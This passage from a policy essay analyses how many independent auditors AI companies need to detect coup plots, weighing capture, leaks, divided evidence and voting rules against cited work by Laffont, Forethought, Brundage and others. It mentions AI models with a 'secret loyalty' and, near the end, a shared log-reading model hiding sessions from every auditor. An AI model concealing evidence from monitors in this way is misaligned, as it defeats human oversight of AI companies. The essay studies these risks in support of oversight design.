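Adding auditors shrinks only the second part of the formula. It can't bring the last column below 10 per cent, because the shared pressure would silence all of them, however many there were.

Each extra auditor also raises the risk of a leak, though. With shared pressure, the second auditor cuts the risk of total capture by 14.4 percentage points and adds 4.8 points to the risk of a leak, so it is worth adding if total capture is at least a third as bad as a leak. The third cuts the risk of total capture by only 2.9 points and adds 4.5 points to the risk of a leak, so total capture would have to be about 1.6 times as bad as a leak to justify adding it. For a fourth, total capture would have to be more than seven times as bad. Someone who mainly fears a coup might still want the fourth auditor, but a company that mainly fears for its trade secrets probably wouldn't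 want the third.

All of this assumes that one honest auditor can see a plot and speak about it. But it might miss the plot, or its contract might let the company redact the finding. If an honest auditor gets a warning out only half the time, and there is no shared pressure on auditors, a single auditor stays silent 60 per cent of the time (20 per cent from capture, plus half of the remaining 80). Two auditors both stay silent 36 per cent of the time, and three all stay silent 22 per cent of the time. Giving each auditor better access and the right to publish could therefore do as much good as adding another auditor.

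### Auditors with the same boss

The United States has had two federal enforcers of competition law since 1914, when Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to work alongside the Justice Department. The official reason was that the department had too much work. Aubert and Laffont doubt this, since a specialised office inside the department could have handled the extra cases. They think Congress also wanted an enforcer it could control more easily, and the new commission ended the executive branch's monopoly on enforcing these laws.

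Both enforcers still have the same names and duties, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the leaders of either. The president would have the same power over the leaders of two public AI auditors in the executive branch from the start.

Auditors with different bosses would do much better. Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, treat a government as many bodies, each with its own constituency, and pressure that works on one may not work on another. Suppose there are two auditors and the shared pressure in the model can't reach one of them, perhaps because it answers to Congress or sits in another country. When the pressure comes, that auditor still has its ordinary 20 per cent chance of capture. The chance that both are captured is then

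0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.056,

or 5.6 per cent. That is better than any number of auditors who all answer to the same president. The example is generous, because a second auditor has to keep its access as well as its independence, and a president who couldn't dismiss it might still stop American companies from letting it in.

### Dividing the information to make bribery harder

In the model, every auditor had a full copy of the evidence. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, study regulators who each have only some of the tasks and some of the means of monitoring. They assume that regulators are self-interested and will hide what they know if a firm rewards them enough, and show that dividing the work can make such deals less attractive.

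In a simplified example with invented numbers, a company may have one or two faults to hide. Hiding one is worth $4 million to the company, and hiding both is worth $10 million. A single auditor who has found both can demand up to $10 million for staying silent.

Suppose instead that two auditors inspect different parts of the company and don't tell each other what they find. An auditor who finds one fault doesn't know if there is another. The company will pay up to $4 million if there isn't, and up to $6 million if there is and the other auditor is also keeping quiet. An auditor who wants to be sure the company accepts will therefore ask for $4 million. Together the two would get $8 million instead of $10 million, so by Tirole's condition the public could keep them honest with a smaller reward.

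Having several auditors can also make bribery less useful. A company that bribes the auditor who reads its usage logs may gain nothing if the auditor of its compute accounts reports an undeclared training job.

The result depends on auditors making what Laffont and Martimort call "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever it has to hide. An auditor willing to risk a refusal might ask for $6 million, and the saving could disappear. The saving would also make little difference in a coup, since plotters who would pay billions for silence wouldn't be deterred by the price of a second bribe.

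The more serious assumption is that the two auditors don't collude. Aubert and Laffont call this the major weakness of the whole line of argument, because regulators who collude perfectly are no better than a single one. Real collusion is usually imperfect, since each regulator can hide things from the other, which makes corrupt bargains harder to strike. But Aubert and Laffont warn that two regulators who supervise each other can easily trade favours. Two AI auditors who rechecked each other's work could each agree to overlook the other's lapses. With three auditors, the first could check the second, the second the third, and the third the first, so none could directly return a favour.

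### What divided auditors miss

Dividing the evidence also gives up the main benefit of having several auditors. As with compartments inside a single auditor, there might be nobody who sees the whole plot. If each auditor holds one piece of the evidence, plotters may need to capture only one of them. If each auditor has the same 20 per cent risk of capture as before, the chance that at least one is captured is 36 per cent with two auditors and 49 per cent with three.

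Honest auditors could also get in each other's way. When England privatised its water companies in 1989, a new regulator, Ofwat, controlled prices, and a separate body looked after the rivers. Their mandates were clear and didn't overlap, but Aubert and Laffont report that the two often gave the companies conflicting signals about what to invest in. Britain also had separate regulators for gas and electricity, but merged them in 1999 because the industries were closely linked.

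An AI company could get conflicting instructions if one auditor told it to keep every log for years and another told it to delete them quickly for security. The company might then use the conflict as an excuse to do whichever it preferred.

A third design assigns each auditor a different group of companies. A leak then exposes fewer companies, and each auditor can see a whole plot at the companies it covers. But a company would again need to corrupt only one auditor, and nobody could compare all the companies unless the auditors shared their findings.

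Searching for signs of a coup plot probably requires at least two auditors who can each see all the evidence at one company, but dividing the evidence between them protects trade secrets better. These approaches can be partly combined. Auditors could work on separate parts of the evidence by default, with a split key that lets either of them ask for the rest.

### How many auditors should have to agree?

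If two auditors see the same evidence and disagree, somebody has to decide what happens next. Aubert and Laffont describe a model by the economists Sah and Stiglitz that compares requiring two people to agree on a decision with letting either one make it alone.

Suppose an honest auditor misses 20 per cent of real plots and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of innocent cases. If either of two auditors can raise the alarm, they miss a plot only when both overlook it, so they catch 96 per cent, though they also raise a false alarm in almost 10 per cent of innocent cases. If both have to agree, false alarms fall to 0.25 per cent, but they catch only 64 per cent of plots.

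Letting either auditor raise the alarm is the better rule if

(chance of a plot) × 0.8 × 0.2 × (harm of missing it) > (chance of no plot) × 0.95 × 0.05 × (harm of a false alarm).

If one case in 1,000 is a real plot, missing a plot has to be about 300 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify letting one auditor act alone. A coup would surely be more than 300 times as harmful as an unnecessary inquiry, but it is less clear that it would be 300 times as harmful as wrongly shutting down a leading AI company for a year. This suggests that a single auditor should be able to open an inquiry, while a long shutdown should need wider agreement.

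The calculation treats the auditors' mistakes as independent. Two auditors who use the same screening software would tend to miss the same plots, so letting either one raise the alarm would catch fewer than 96 per cent.

### Does the argument against one AI project apply to one auditor?

Some people want Western governments to merge the leading efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought calls the overall effect of a merger very unclear, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

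The paper argues that a single project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its malpractice. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall behind. It would also grow closer to the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Its designers could add checks and balances, but these would depend on policy instead of competition, so a later leader could more easily drop them.

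Some of this doesn't apply to an auditor, which doesn't build or sell models. Having only one auditor wouldn't limit the public's access to AI. The companies would still compete, and their researchers could still examine each other's public models for signs of a hidden loyalty. Forethought itself suggests that several projects could operate under a central body that approves the training of much more capable models. So someone can oppose a single AI project and support a single regulator without contradiction.

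The points about expertise and government apply much better to a single auditor. If nobody outside the auditor can see internal use, nobody outside can tell whether it has ignored something. A president would find it easier to befriend or threaten one auditor than several. The worry about checks that depend on policy applies too, since a single auditor that dropped those checks wouldn't lose business to a more honest rival.

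Centralisation could strengthen or weaken security. Forethought expects a single project to have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but also to attract earlier and more serious attacks. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. A single auditor could likewise be more or less secure than several. In the model, each auditor had a 5 per cent chance of leaking, regardless of how many there were. If a single auditor attracted enough attackers to raise its risk to 10 per cent, a leak would be slightly more likely than with two ordinary auditors combined.

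Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively leans towards a single international project, though it counts concentration of power among the main drawbacks. An international auditor would have a similar appeal, because no single president could dismiss its head. But UNSCOM's history shows that one powerful member can still make heavy use of such a body for its own ends.

### An auditor of auditors

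Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style non-profit that would oversee several private auditors. They hope it could keep up with the industry because it would be outside the government.

A board that oversees the auditors could make each one harder to capture, for example by re-examining a sample of its work. But it would also give a government a way to put pressure on all of them at once. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the board halves the risk of capturing each auditor separately, from 20 to 10 per cent, but raises the risk of shared pressure capturing them all from 10 to 12 per cent. With one auditor, the total chance of capture falls from 28 to 21 per cent. With two, the chance that both are captured falls from 13.6 to 12.9 per cent. With three, the chance that all are captured rises from 10.7 to 12.1 per cent. In this example, oversight helps most when there are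 few auditors.

The overseer's main penalty, removing an auditor's accreditation, would be hard to use if there were only two accredited auditors. Removing one would create a monopoly, and both would know that the overseer wanted to avoid this. A fine or a ban on particular inspectors would be a more believable threat.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest a lighter check, in which companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay independent researchers to study how good the audits are and publish the results. These researchers would have no power over an auditor and probably no access to its raw evidence, so they would miss a well-hidden plot. But a government that had captured the official overseer would still have to deal with them.

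### Several teams with nothing in common

AAL-4's rule that audit teams should have "no shared dependencies" is very demanding if taken literally. The teams would need different funders, different people to appoint them, different software and computers, and different ways of getting evidence. If every team read its logs from one feed supplied by the company, an engineer could hide a session from all of them by removing it from that feed.

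AAL-4's surprise inspections would give some protection against this, and whistleblowers could earn bounties for revealing computing power that a company hadn't accounted for. Other specialists would test the verification system by trying to fool it. Brundage and colleagues also think an AAL-4 audit may need representatives from more than one country, which would help against pressure from a single government.

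However, they allow for a single lead auditor running the audit, with subcontractors doing much of the work. That could undo the benefit of having several teams. If three teams send their findings to the same lead auditor, and only the lead auditor may publish, capturing that auditor is enough to capture the audit. Each team would need its own right to warn someone outside.

### Mixing public and private auditors

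Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing in nine high-risk fields, including aviation, nuclear cyber security and medical software. Eight of the cases are from the United States, and the one on large online platforms is from the EU. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, and the risks were uncertain or could seriously harm outsiders. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market.

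In aviation, for instance, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

Frontier AI looks more like aviation. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that involve examining a model's internals. Private auditors, appointed from a pool according to their expertise and working under public oversight, could handle governance, security and tests that only involve querying a model. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for its share of the work.

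The study describes how auditing regimes work but doesn't measure whether they work well. It assumes that a regime is effective if its auditors suit the industry's risks, so a widely used but poor arrangement would still count as evidence for the pattern. The study also covers only civilian uses, and none of its criteria cover the possibility that the government itself misuses the technology.

That omission matters a great deal for a coup auditor. Stein and colleagues would give public bodies a direct role in the tests most likely to reveal a secret loyalty, and a president who wanted such a loyalty could pressure those bodies. Their mix would still be safer than a purely public system if some private auditors could also look inside models and publish without the public body's permission.

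### Four firms, and how separate they are

Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit most of the largest listed companies in the United States. A large bank that wants to replace one of them as its auditor may have only one other to choose from. If one of the remaining three does the bank's internal auditing and another is designing its financial computer systems, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act rules out both. A regulator might also hesitate to close one of the four because only three would remain.

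The Big Four accounting firms compete for clients, and a scandal at one can benefit the others. But all four take fees from the companies they audit, follow PCAOB standards, and recruit similar people. A weakness in the fee system or the standards would therefore affect all of them, so judging the system's safety by the number of firms would overstate it.

In Gujarat's old system, many separate audit firms filed much the same false reports without anybody organising it, because they all depended on fees from the factories they audited.

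AI evaluators are far less independent than the model assumes. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, sometimes alongside Redwood. Brundage's proposal has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are three of OpenAI's four outside assessors. This doesn't make anyone less honest, but in such a small field the person checking an audit will often know the person who carried it out.

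Shared tools may be a bigger problem for evaluators than shared friends. Three evaluators with separate offices, funders and staff might all use the same company's model to read the logs because it is the best available. If that model had a secret loyalty, it could hide the same session from all three.
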